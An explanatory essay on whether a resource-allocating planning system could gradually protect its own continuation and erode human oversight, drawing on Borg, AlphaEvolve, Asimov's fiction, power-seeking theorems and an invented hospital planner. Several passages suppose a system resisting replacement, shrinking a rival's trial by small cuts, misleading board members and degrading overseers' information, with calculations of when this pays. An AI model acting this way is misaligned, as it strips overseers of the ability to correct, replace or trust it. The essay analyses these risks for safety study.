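# Can a resource-allocating planning system gradually pursue its own interests and escape human oversight?

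## What would it mean for a planning system to have interests of its own?

A planning system is software that repeatedly divides scarce resources among claimants by forecasting their needs and optimising a stated measure. Companies and public bodies use such systems to place computing jobs on servers, move stock between warehouses, draw up staff rotas and ration public services. Most of these systems are ordinary optimisation programs, but organisations are handing more of the work to machine learning and to AI agents. This raises the AI safety question of whether an allocator could, through many small decisions that each look reasonable, come to favour its own continuation, and whether the people in charge could lose the practical ability to correct it. Continuation here means staying switched on and keeping its budget, authority and present objective.

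### How a planning system works

Google's Borg decides which of the company's machines runs which program. It is a useful case because its engineers described it in detail in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015). The system they describe runs hundreds of thousands of jobs and manages machines in units called cells, with a median of about 10,000 machines per cell.

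The cycle starts from Google's objective, which is to keep its machines busy because a few percentage points of extra use can save millions of dollars. Borg has to pursue this objective within constraints. A program may need a certain type of processor, production work is not allowed to evict other production work, and every user has a quota that people set outside Borg.

Borg then forecasts how much memory and processor time each program will need, because users tend to request too much. The estimate starts at the requested amount, falls slowly after 300 seconds towards actual use plus a safety margin, and rises quickly if use exceeds it. Borg recalculates the estimate every few seconds and lends the difference between the request and the estimate to less important work. About 20% of the workload in a median cell runs on this reclaimed capacity.

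Borg takes waiting tasks in order of priority, finds machines that could run each one, scores them and picks the best. If that machine is too full, Borg kills lower-priority tasks to make room.

The last step is to measure the result and update the system. In November 2013 the engineers cut the safety margin in a live cell sharply for one week and moderately for the next, then restored it. Programs ran out of memory slightly more often during those two weeks. The engineers judged the savings worth it and gave other cells the moderate setting.

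Google has since moved part of the forecasting to machine learning. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how much longer a virtual machine (a rented slice of a server) will run. In one example, a virtual machine is expected to run for 0.2 days when it starts, for four more days once it has run for a day, and for ten more once it has run for a week. These revisions matter because 88% of virtual machines last less than an hour, while the rest use 98% of the resources. Google periodically retrains the model on recent data, so what happened under earlier allocations affects later ones.

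### AI that allocates what AI runs on

Borg also supplies a case of AI improving an allocator. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better versions become starting points for the next round. Engineers applied it to Borg's scoring step, and the rule it found fits on one line. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory:

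score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Borg places a job on the machine with the highest score when its other objectives allow. A machine scores −2.2 if the job would take 10% of both its processor capacity and its memory, and −4.75 if the job would take 10% of the processor capacity but 40% of the memory. The rule steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave the rest of the other unusable.

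Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources after more than a year in production. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and it also sped up a core calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

In this case, AI allocates a resource that AI depends on, but it shows no self-interest. Neither of the two quantities in the scheduling rule refers to AlphaEvolve, Gemini or Borg. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. Engineers chose the measure of success, tested the rule in a simulator and on unseen data, and decided to deploy it. People at Google also wanted Gemini to train faster.

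The dependence is growing, though. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent is now a core part of the company's infrastructure, and the company regularly uses it to design its next AI chips. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that any Google Cloud customer can now run it on their own code, with an evaluation function they define.

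*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes how Google's engineers avoided one loop of this kind. Forecasting models usually run on dedicated servers, but Borg would have allocated those servers too, so a failure in the model could have brought down the scheduler that the model depended on. The engineers instead built the model into the scheduler's own program. They did this for reliability, not out of concern that the system might pursue its own interests.

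Verma and colleagues report that the program controlling a busy Borg cell uses only 10 to 14 processor cores, so even if Borg gave itself far more than its fair share, the excess would hardly show in the accounts.

### A hospital planner that shares its own budget

In an invented case, discussed again below, a regional hospital authority uses a planner to allocate staff, beds, medicines and computing. The official measure of performance is the number of patients treated within the recommended waiting time. The law fixes minimum staffing, and the authority fixes the total budget. Each week the planner forecasts admissions and issues an allocation, and each month engineers retrain it on the resulting figures. Its own servers, data collection and maintenance come out of the same budget as the nurses, so its upkeep competes directly with the services it allocates resources to.

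Most of the planner's decisions do not affect its own future. Whether a nurse works in cardiology or orthopaedics on Tuesday makes no difference to whether the authority keeps the planner. The maintenance budget does affect its future, because it funds the planner's servers with money that could otherwise go to the wards. So do decisions that affect its replacement, because a trial of a rival product needs technicians, computing time and a few wards, and the planner allocates all of them. It also assigns the clerks who record waiting times, so it can influence the data the authority uses to judge it.

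The least obvious case concerns the experienced bed managers who could run the hospitals without the planning system. In a quiet week, the hours they spend practising manual planning look like spare capacity. Moving the managers to the wards shortens waits, but after enough quiet weeks nobody can plan by hand any more.

None of this is improper in itself, since better forecasts may well help more patients than another nurse would. An allocation is self-serving only if it gives the system or its upkeep more than the official measure, applied impartially, would justify. Suppose a new server and a new scanner cost the same and would each get forty more patients seen on time. A planner that reliably buys the server is favouring itself. But the estimate of forty probably comes from the planner, which makes this test hard to apply.

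### Three meanings of "its own interests"

In the most demanding sense, a planner has interests of its own when it reasons from a goal. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that what matters is goal-directedness, rather than sentience or malice. A system is goal-directed when its behaviour closely fits the maximisation of some objective. A hospital planner of this sort would include itself in its model of the future. It might calculate that its replacement next spring would lengthen waits, and therefore count a delay to the rival's trial as a benefit to patients. Staying in operation would be a means to its official goal, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts for agents with very different goals. Clark cautions that a good fit shows only that some objective describes the behaviour, not that the objective is the system's own.

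A learned bias does not require a model of the future. Suppose that wards with more clerks and sensors keep more complete records, and that complete records show more patients treated on time. A model trained on those records may learn that resources do more good in such wards and keep sending money there. The planner then receives more data, even though nothing in its software represents the planner itself. In principle, one could tell the two cases apart by informing the system that it will be shut down on Friday. Only a planner that reasons about its own continuation would have a reason to change its allocations.

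The interest can also be a pattern of behavior that persists because it attracts funding, with no aim behind it. Suppose the authority tries several versions of the planner, which differ by chance in how much they spend on data collection. At each annual budget meeting, it renews the versions with the best-documented results. Those that spend more on data collection tend to survive, and after a few rounds the planner routinely spends heavily on it.

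AlphaEvolve uses the same mechanism. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs that improves through a loop mimicking natural selection, and none of the programs needs to aim at surviving. AlphaEvolve's users write down the score that decides which programs survive, but a hospital authority may be selecting for something it never wrote down. The outcome may look just like a learned bias from outside. Better training data could fix a learned bias, but a pattern kept by selection will return for as long as the renewal process rewards it.

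None of these meanings requires consciousness. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent optimises whatever objective people configure and has no independent interest in consolidating authority for its own sake, so power moves to whoever designs and configures the agent. That seems right about Borg, and it is a fair caution against assuming that software has ambition. But the argument only rules out valuing authority as an end in itself. An agent could still value authority as a means, and neither a skewed record nor a careless renewal process depends on the agent valuing anything.

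### Formal authority and effective oversight

The hospital authority's board has formal authority over the planner, which is the legal right to overrule it at any time. Effective oversight is the knowledge, time and alternatives the board would need to use that right. The sociologist Max Weber, on whom *The Authority Resolution Framework* draws, had already distinguished the right to issue a command from the probability that anyone obeys it.

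*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have an action available that would prevent the harm (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it (epistemic access), be able to carry out that action (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). A hospital director who can cancel any allocation, but has only two minutes to review each one and no second forecast for comparison, has causal power but little epistemic access.

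Adding an explanation to each allocation might not help her. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. It argues that approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise the checkpoint may become a formality, and the person who signs may take the blame for outcomes beyond her control.

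Air-traffic control comes closer to the ideal. In the example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers may immediately ignore or override a recommendation and may disable a malfunctioning system. They also know the traffic patterns, the aircraft and the local airspace, and they interact with the system continuously. An override, meaning a human decision to replace, change or stop what a system has decided, is much more useful when the person making it has that knowledge.

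People can oversee a planning system without approving every decision it makes. Several Borg cells receive more than 10,000 tasks a minute, too many for anyone to review one by one. Verma and colleagues report that administrators can instead delete or modify any job, and that engineers can load a saved state into a simulator to check whether a proposed change would evict important work.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. If the clerks stop recording waits at one hospital, the board can no longer sense what is happening there, whatever the reason they stopped. So people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Writers on gradual disempowerment have extended this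 possibility to whole societies.

Such changes could come about through drift, in which steps each too small for anyone to notice add up to a lasting change in what a system's decisions favour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process in which people give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money.

Small errors can accumulate without causing drift. Ling and colleagues consider a scheduler that places 70 supposedly short-lived virtual machines on a server. If each has a 1% chance of being long-lived, the chance that at least one will keep the server occupied is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or slightly more than half. But the server becomes free when that machine exits, and the scheduler's preferences don't change. By contrast, the hospital planner would have drifted if, after three years of minor adjustments, it put data collection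 ahead of nursing to a degree that nobody had chosen.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov put most of these elements into a 1950 short story, "The Evitable Conflict". In the 2050s, four supercomputers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four Regions. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices some small faults. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is falling short. No human can check the Machines, because each generation's calculations produced the design of the next. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel error, it replies that the matter admits of no explanation.

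Byerley discovers that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and concludes that they are sabotaging the system by ignoring its instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the Machines themselves are making slight errors to remove their opponents from their positions. The Machines must protect humanity from harm, and losing them would harm humanity, so "their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." Disobedience does not help, because the Machines treat it as data and allow for it in their next answer. Byerley keeps his office and his legal powers, but Calvin predicts that any attempt to outlaw the Society will fail.

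The story is an early statement of the idea, but it isn't evidence for it. Clark remarks that Asimov's Machines get there "in fiction and by authorial fiat". Asimov gave them enough command of economics and human behaviour to aim a small error at a particular person's career. He was also not neutral about the outcome. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin calls it wonderful, and Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, connects her approval with a belief in the good of centralised government that runs through much of Asimov's early fiction. Even within the story, nobody confirms Calvin's account. She admits that it is a guess, and the sabotage Byerley suspects would produce the same late canal and surplus steel.

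## Would a system built to allocate well have reason to keep itself running?

Asimov's Machines protect themselves only so that they can keep protecting humanity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that similar reasoning would arise in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He called the results "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

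The argument is that a system pursuing any goal does better if it can model its own operation and improve it. To tell an improvement from a mistake, it needs a precise statement of its goal, and if it has conflicting goals, it has to weigh them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing machine that should also play checkers and must decide how much each game matters. Economists handle this with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. If a system chooses its actions to make that number as high as possible, switching it off or rewriting the function usually lowers the number it can expect to reach. Clark quotes the best-known illustration, a chess robot that resists being turned off and copies itself onto other machines unless its designers take special precautions.

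Most steps of this argument are already in place for an allocator, because its designers have given it a measure to maximise. However, it may lack any representation of itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His first example is staying in operation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often help achieve it if the agent is still running then, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if its designers placed no value on its survival.

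For software, though, Bostrom considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival. A program that can move between machines has little reason to protect any one installation. The hospital authority could move its planner to new servers without setting back the planner's objective. If the authority replaced the waiting-time target with a different one, that would set back the original objective even though the servers never stopped.

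### What replacement costs the hospital planner

Suppose the planner counts results over the next ten years. It scores 100 points a year on its official measure and forecasts that its successor would score 80. At the end of each year, there is a 10% chance that the authority replaces it for good.

The planner will certainly run in the first year. It has a 90% chance of running in the second year and an 81% chance of running in the third. The expected loss in year *t* is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ⁻¹), and over ten years the losses add up as follows:

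20 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.19 + 0.271 + … + 0.613) ≈ 70 points

If the planner could halve the yearly chance of replacement to 5%, the expected loss would fall by about 30 points, to about 40. The planner would therefore gain from halving the chance as long as it gave up less than about 30 points to do so, which is roughly 3% of what it expects to deliver over the decade.

| Years counted | Expected loss at 10% a year | Expected loss at 5% a year | Most that halving the chance is worth |
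|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 69.7 | 39.5 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 224.3 | 143.4 | 80.9 |

How much a planner gains from protecting itself against replacement depends heavily on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts consequences. A planner that counts only the current year gains nothing, because the authority cannot replace it before the year is over. Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks the value of each year relative to the one before. With no end date, halving the chance of replacement is worth less than 2 points at a factor of 0.5 and about 33 points at a factor of 0.9.

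The result also depends on how well the planner expects its successor to perform. If the successor would score 110, replacement has an expected gain of about 35 points over the decade, and the planner should favor it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case of this exception, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal destroys itself so that the more capable one can take over.

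But a forecast of 80 may mean that the successor is worse at the job, in which case the authority is making a mistake and patients will wait longer, or it may mean that the authority's priorities have changed. The authority may now care more about how well patients recover than about how long they wait, and have bought a system that pursues recovery. That system would also score 80 on the old measure, so the old planner would have the same 30-point reason to stay in place. The calculation is least favourable to replacement when the authority has changed its mind about the objective, which is when it most needs to be able to replace its planner.

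The forecast is also doubtful because the planner has years of records about its own performance and perhaps none about its rival's. A cautious forecasting method might give the rival a lower score for that reason alone. The calculation also assumes that the authority would choose a successor that scores worse on the planner's measure. If half of all possible successors would score 80 and the other half 120, the average is 100 and there is no expected loss.

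The remaining factor is how much protection would take from other uses of the same resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, as long as no other action had a higher expected value. In a hospital, some other action, such as hiring another nurse, nearly always has a higher expected value.

The planner isn't obviously being self-serving if protecting itself saves more than it uses. If the forecasts are right, giving up 20 points to save 30 gets more patients seen on time. But the planner would be making a decision that belongs to the board, based on its own forecast about its rival.

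### Why more goals favour staying on

The hospital calculation concerns one planner with one known measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, investigated how often staying on would be the better choice across all the measures an agent might have. They modelled the agent's world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and studied the policies that collect the most reward. A small example shows how the proof works:

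```
            +--> OFF (for good)
            |
  START ----+
            |             +--> PLAN A (for good)
            |             |
            +--> ON ------+
                          |
                          +--> PLAN B (for good)
```

Let the agent maximise its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the place where it ends up matters. Now give the three end states the rewards 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to do this:

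| OFF | PLAN A | PLAN B | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | OFF |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | OFF |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | ON |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | ON |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | ON |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | ON |

ON is better in four cases out of six. Swapping the rewards of OFF and PLAN A turns every case in which OFF is best into one in which ON is best, and ON is also better in the cases where PLAN B has the highest reward. If ON kept a hundred permanent plans available, and the highest reward were equally likely to belong to OFF or any one of those plans, ON would be the better move in 100 cases out of 101.

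Turner and colleagues proved this in general. For any reward function, they considered every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. If the larger branch contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the larger branch is better under at least as many of these reassignments as the smaller one is. They defined an agent's power in a state as the best it could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, OFF in the diagram has a power of 1/2. ON has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

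The same argument applies to Pac-Man. Moving into an adjacent ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving away leads to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, and most of these don't resemble the game's actual score.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers finite environments and exactly optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. The result on shutdown concerns long-run average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. At a factor of 0, an agent looks only one step ahead, and the two branches are equally likely to be optimal if every state's reward comes from the same distribution. The theorem also gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although designers try to choose good ones. Clark points out that Turner himself has since argued that reward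 is not what trained policies optimise.

OFF also leads to no other state in the diagram, which is more realistic for a game than for a hospital. When the authority retires its planner, patients keep arriving and another system treats them, well or badly. The old planner's measure still assigns a definite value to that future, and the value may be high.

### Useful, likely and catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that writers on the subject conflate three claims. The first, that power or survival would be useful for many goals, is easy to grant. The second, that agents would be likely to pursue them, is harder to show, because most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness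 and the welfare of others. The third, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, is harder still to show. Arguments for existential catastrophe need this third claim, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

The hospital planner is more likely than a philosopher to pursue something because it is useful, since its measure counts only waiting times. Unless someone adds the board's right to choose its own planner, either as a constraint or as something worth points, nothing in the measure counts against the 30 points.

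Thorstad also answers the usual informal argument that engineers may reward the wrong thing or that a system may learn the wrong goal. He accepts that both happen. One agent, rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in systems that understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. He concedes that goals could be dramatically wrong when engineers have to write them as simple formulas, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos.

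A conventional planning program has this kind of formula but seldom has a model of its own replacement. A planner built on a language model could reason about its replacement and would have some grasp of why the board might object to interference. The worrying combination is a planner that reasons like a language model but makes its decisions by a formula, as a conventional program does. An organisation could easily build one by asking a language model to maximise a performance figure.

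One of Thorstad's three further objections to the theorem is that it addresses the wrong premise. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. This is a fair point about catastrophe, but it has little force against the gradual claim, where avoiding replacement is the behaviour in question.

Another objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single OFF state with a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. By the theorem's method of counting, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. In the small diagram, splitting OFF into three states would make it the better branch in three cases out of five. If agents really would choose Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to retire them. But a sensible agent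 might treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers could be swapped mathematically, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming a robber. Training also doesn't assign goals at random.

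I think this objection defeats the theorem as a forecast about particular systems, but it offers the hospital authority little comfort, because the expected loss of 70 points came from the measure the authority chose and didn't depend on reshuffling anything.

### Random goals and the missing bias towards survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by granting that a superintelligent agent might have any desires at all and treating them as a random draw. He then works out which choices those desires would make rational in particular decisions. Like Thorstad, he separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. For example, a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

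Between any two acts, random desires give even odds. Whatever the acts lead to, Sia is as likely to prefer the results of one as the results of the other. Gallow does find three biases in more complicated decisions:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, because her future self will then choose by her present standards.
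- She is more likely to make choices that allow further choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and no reason to expect any one to be the best, waiting is the better first move nine times out of ten.

None of these is a bias towards survival. Gallow illustrates the difference with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, which carries a one-in-six chance of death but lets her choose again if she survives. The bias towards options that leave more choices later favours pulling the trigger. Staying alive and keeping options open conflict in this game, although they coincide in the diagram with OFF and ON.

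The biases can also conflict with each other. In a comment on his own draft, Gallow noted that one bias favors plans for gaining power because they offer more choices, while another disfavors them because they leave more to chance. He had no idea which would be stronger. Other philosophers doubt parts of the thesis that Gallow keeps. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. An allocator largely avoids this problem, since promoting its goal means raising its expected score.

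Gallow's results describe what someone could predict while knowing nothing about an agent's desires. He sets aside the possibility that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. The hospital authority knows more than this observer because it wrote the measure and can inspect the decision. It may therefore be able to reach a much firmer answer than a bias, whether that answer is yes or no. In Gallow's example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only lose time by gathering resources. A planner that optimises one week's rota is in much the same position.

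### When the thesis predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. He defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, while an agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and has others to choose from. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival. If survival widens its range of lotteries in every direction, it will almost certainly choose to survive, and will accept some loss or risk to do so.

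This reasoning applies better to destroying a planner than to replacing it. A hospital planner that keeps running but does nothing leaves the wards without a plan, whereas a successor would give them one. Replacement can lead to an outcome that the planner could never produce itself, so a planner may have reason to favor being replaced by a better system.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might have two options for influencing which of three outcomes occurs. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If the agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, the first option is better, with an expected score of 1 instead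 of 4/5. If it values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the second is better, with an expected score of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Nobody can say which option gives the agent more useful power without knowing which outcomes it values.

The problem is less serious when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that the thesis may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and closes off other options.

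The hospital planner is bound by its budget, the law and the board, so it clearly belongs in that second world. We can predict very little about it from an argument that starts from ignorance of its goals, so any case for concern has to be based on the measure it actually optimizes and the actions open to it.

### The cost of a standing veto

Clark builds his reply without any random draw of goals. He considers an agent whose goal takes time and requires the agent to keep operating, while people retain a standing power to stop or redirect it. Let *X* be what the agent would achieve if nobody ever used this veto, *v* the probability that they use it, and *L* the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect to achieve

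*X* − *vL*

For the hospital planner, *X* is 1,000 points over ten years. There is about a 61% chance that the authority replaces the planner in time to affect the score, and the average loss if it does is about 114 points, so the expected loss is 70 points, as before. Anything that lowers *v* while leaving the rest unchanged raises the expected score, whatever the goal is.

The claim holds only for an agent with what Clark calls a settled goal. Such an agent doesn't expect its overseers' corrections to reveal anything about its objective or to catch its mistakes. The claim doesn't cover agents that are unsure of their goal, or a planner that is certain of its goal but expects the board to notice when its forecasts go wrong. That planner may find the board's veto worth keeping.

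A reason to reduce the veto's use is not yet a reason to take any particular step. Clark compares complying with three alternatives, which are making oneself indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them or their power. He prices each alternative with the same formula:

gain = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance of success, Δ is the loss avoided by succeeding, *c* is the loss from the attempt itself, and *p* is the chance of provoking an intervention that would not otherwise have happened. *d′* is the loss from that intervention, and *d* is the loss the agent already expected.

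Suppose the hospital planner can try to halve its yearly chance of replacement, and trying does not itself lose any points. Success saves 30 points. If the board notices and replaces the planner at once, the loss is 20 points a year for ten years. That total of 200 is 130 more than the expected loss without an attempt. If these are the only two outcomes, trying improves the expected result only when the chance of provoking the board is below about 19%.

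The returns also shrink. Halving the yearly chance from 10% to 5% saves 30 points, halving it again saves 18, and a third halving saves 10. Clark likewise observes, more generally, that the incentive is weakest where an agent has already managed its overseers most successfully.

### Why a benevolent goal may not help

Giving the planner a kinder objective would not remove all of the danger. Clark accepts that a goal which truly requires human welfare rules out destroying the people whose welfare it counts, but such a goal doesn't rule out managing the few people who hold the veto.

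Suppose the authority replaces its waiting-time target with the total welfare of the region's two million residents, and twelve board members can overrule the planner. Misleading the board may harm those twelve people, but they make up only six millionths of the population. If misleading them recovered 3% of what the goal could achieve, the harm would be far too small to deter the planner. Under Clark's way of valuing the harm, about 60,000 people would have to hold the veto before the harm to them outweighed the gain, even if being misled destroyed their welfare entirely.

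As Clark states, the figure assumes that welfare is a simple sum, that the harm falls only on the people misled, and that the agent sees no corrective value in oversight. He also assumes, without evidence, that one ratio in the calculation equals 1. The argument fails if the objective forbids all deception of overseers, or if it counts living under an unaccountable system as a harm to everyone governed by it. A hospital authority could adopt either rule, but it would have to add the rule deliberately, because data on waiting times are unlikely to include it.

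The board may also stop intervening for a good reason. Clark calls it trust when the board has accurate figures, could still replace the planner, and leaves it alone because it performs well. He calls it capture when the board leaves the planner alone because the planner has degraded the board's information or alternatives. Both lower the chance of replacement and may raise the planner's score by the same amount. The board may be unable to tell them apart, particularly when the planner decides which hospitals have enough clerks to record their waiting times.

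Clark concedes to Gallow that an argument showing the direction of a tendency but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly treats the older argument as a possible reason for a system to stay active, and reviews early laboratory tests of whether real models act on that reason.

### How much a gradual version needs

The objections mainly weaken predictions of catastrophe from agents with unknown goals. A claim that a planning system could slowly come to protect itself assumes much less, since a 3% distortion in one organisation's budget would be enough to make it true. It doesn't require most possible goals to favour survival, or the planner to have any prospect of absolute power.

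A planner has reason to keep itself running only if it counts results over several years, has a model that includes its own replacement, and predicts that its successor would do worse on the current measure. It also needs an action within its authority that makes replacement less likely and gains more on that measure than it loses. Most allocators in use today don't meet the first two conditions. Borg, for example, only matches jobs to machines, so it never calculates the effects of being replaced.

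An organisation could supply the missing conditions without intending to. If the hospital authority asks its planner for a ten-year equipment and software budget, it lengthens the planner's horizon. If it also asks for a comparison of the planner with rival products, it adds the planner's replacement to the model. Both requests are sensible, and together they give the planner everything it needs for the 70-point calculation except a reason to trust the board's judgement.

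The system would then have reason to prefer small steps, which are less likely to provoke the board. Cancelling the rival's trial would be conspicuous, and at a 30% risk of immediate replacement it would fail the test above. Assigning the trial one fewer technician each month might carry almost no risk, and that month's waiting times could plausibly explain each cut.

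## How can small decisions add up when none of them looks wrong?

Suppose the hospital authority has a fixed budget of $10 million a month, and the planner's own upkeep takes 2% of it, or $200,000. The next month the planner allots 1% more to upkeep. The extra $2,000 pays for a few sensors, and nobody objects. If upkeep keeps growing by 1% relative to the month before, its share after ten years is

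2% × 1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 6.6%

The planner then costs about $660,000 a month. The authority's accounting software flags any budget line that changes by more than 5% in a month, and it has never flagged this one in ten years. It also wouldn't flag growth of 4.9% a month, and at that rate upkeep would take up the whole budget in less than seven years if nothing else stopped it.

The extra money may be well spent, since the planner might do far more after ten years than it did at the start. But nobody at the authority decided to triple its share.

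Small steps add up like this only if most of them go the same way. If upkeep rose or fell by 1% at random each month, its share would have about a two-in-three chance of being between 1.8% and 2.2% after ten years. So something has to bias the steps in one direction, although the bias can be very weak. A planner that calculates the cost of its own replacement would introduce such a bias. Simpler processes can too, and researchers have studied several of them in systems that have no model of themselves.

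### Records that follow resources

Predictive policing software forecasts crime from past records and recommends where to patrol, and the patrols then produce new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. Any crime in the other district goes unrecorded that day.

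Suppose crime is equally common in both districts. The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting record and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the long-run split averages 60 to 40, however many years of patrols follow. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin would soon find that the two had equal crime rates.

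Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B finds one 11% of the time. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, B would get about 52% of them, but in the model it eventually gets them all. When the patrols are evenly split, B produces 52.4% of the new records, which is more than its share of patrols, so its share rises. When B gets 90% of the patrols, it produces 90.8% of the new records, so its share keeps rising toward 100%.

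This can take an extremely long time when the rates are close. At 10% and 11%, B's records have to grow about 86-fold, on average, to raise its share of the urn from half to 60%. The loop runs much faster when old records expire, because the urn stops filling up and new balls don't lose their influence on the proportions. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. When they paired the two busiest districts, the simulations converged on sending all the patrols to the busiest one, which should have received 56.7%.

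Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those reports come in regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the busiest Oakland district gets about 60% of patrols under the paper's formula, not far above the correct share. Ensign and colleagues also found that police can correct for the loop by discarding a larger share of the incidents they discover in places they patrol more often. If 90% of patrols go to A, police discard 90% of the incidents they discover there. Both remedies assume that the records track true crime rates, apart from the effect of where patrols go.

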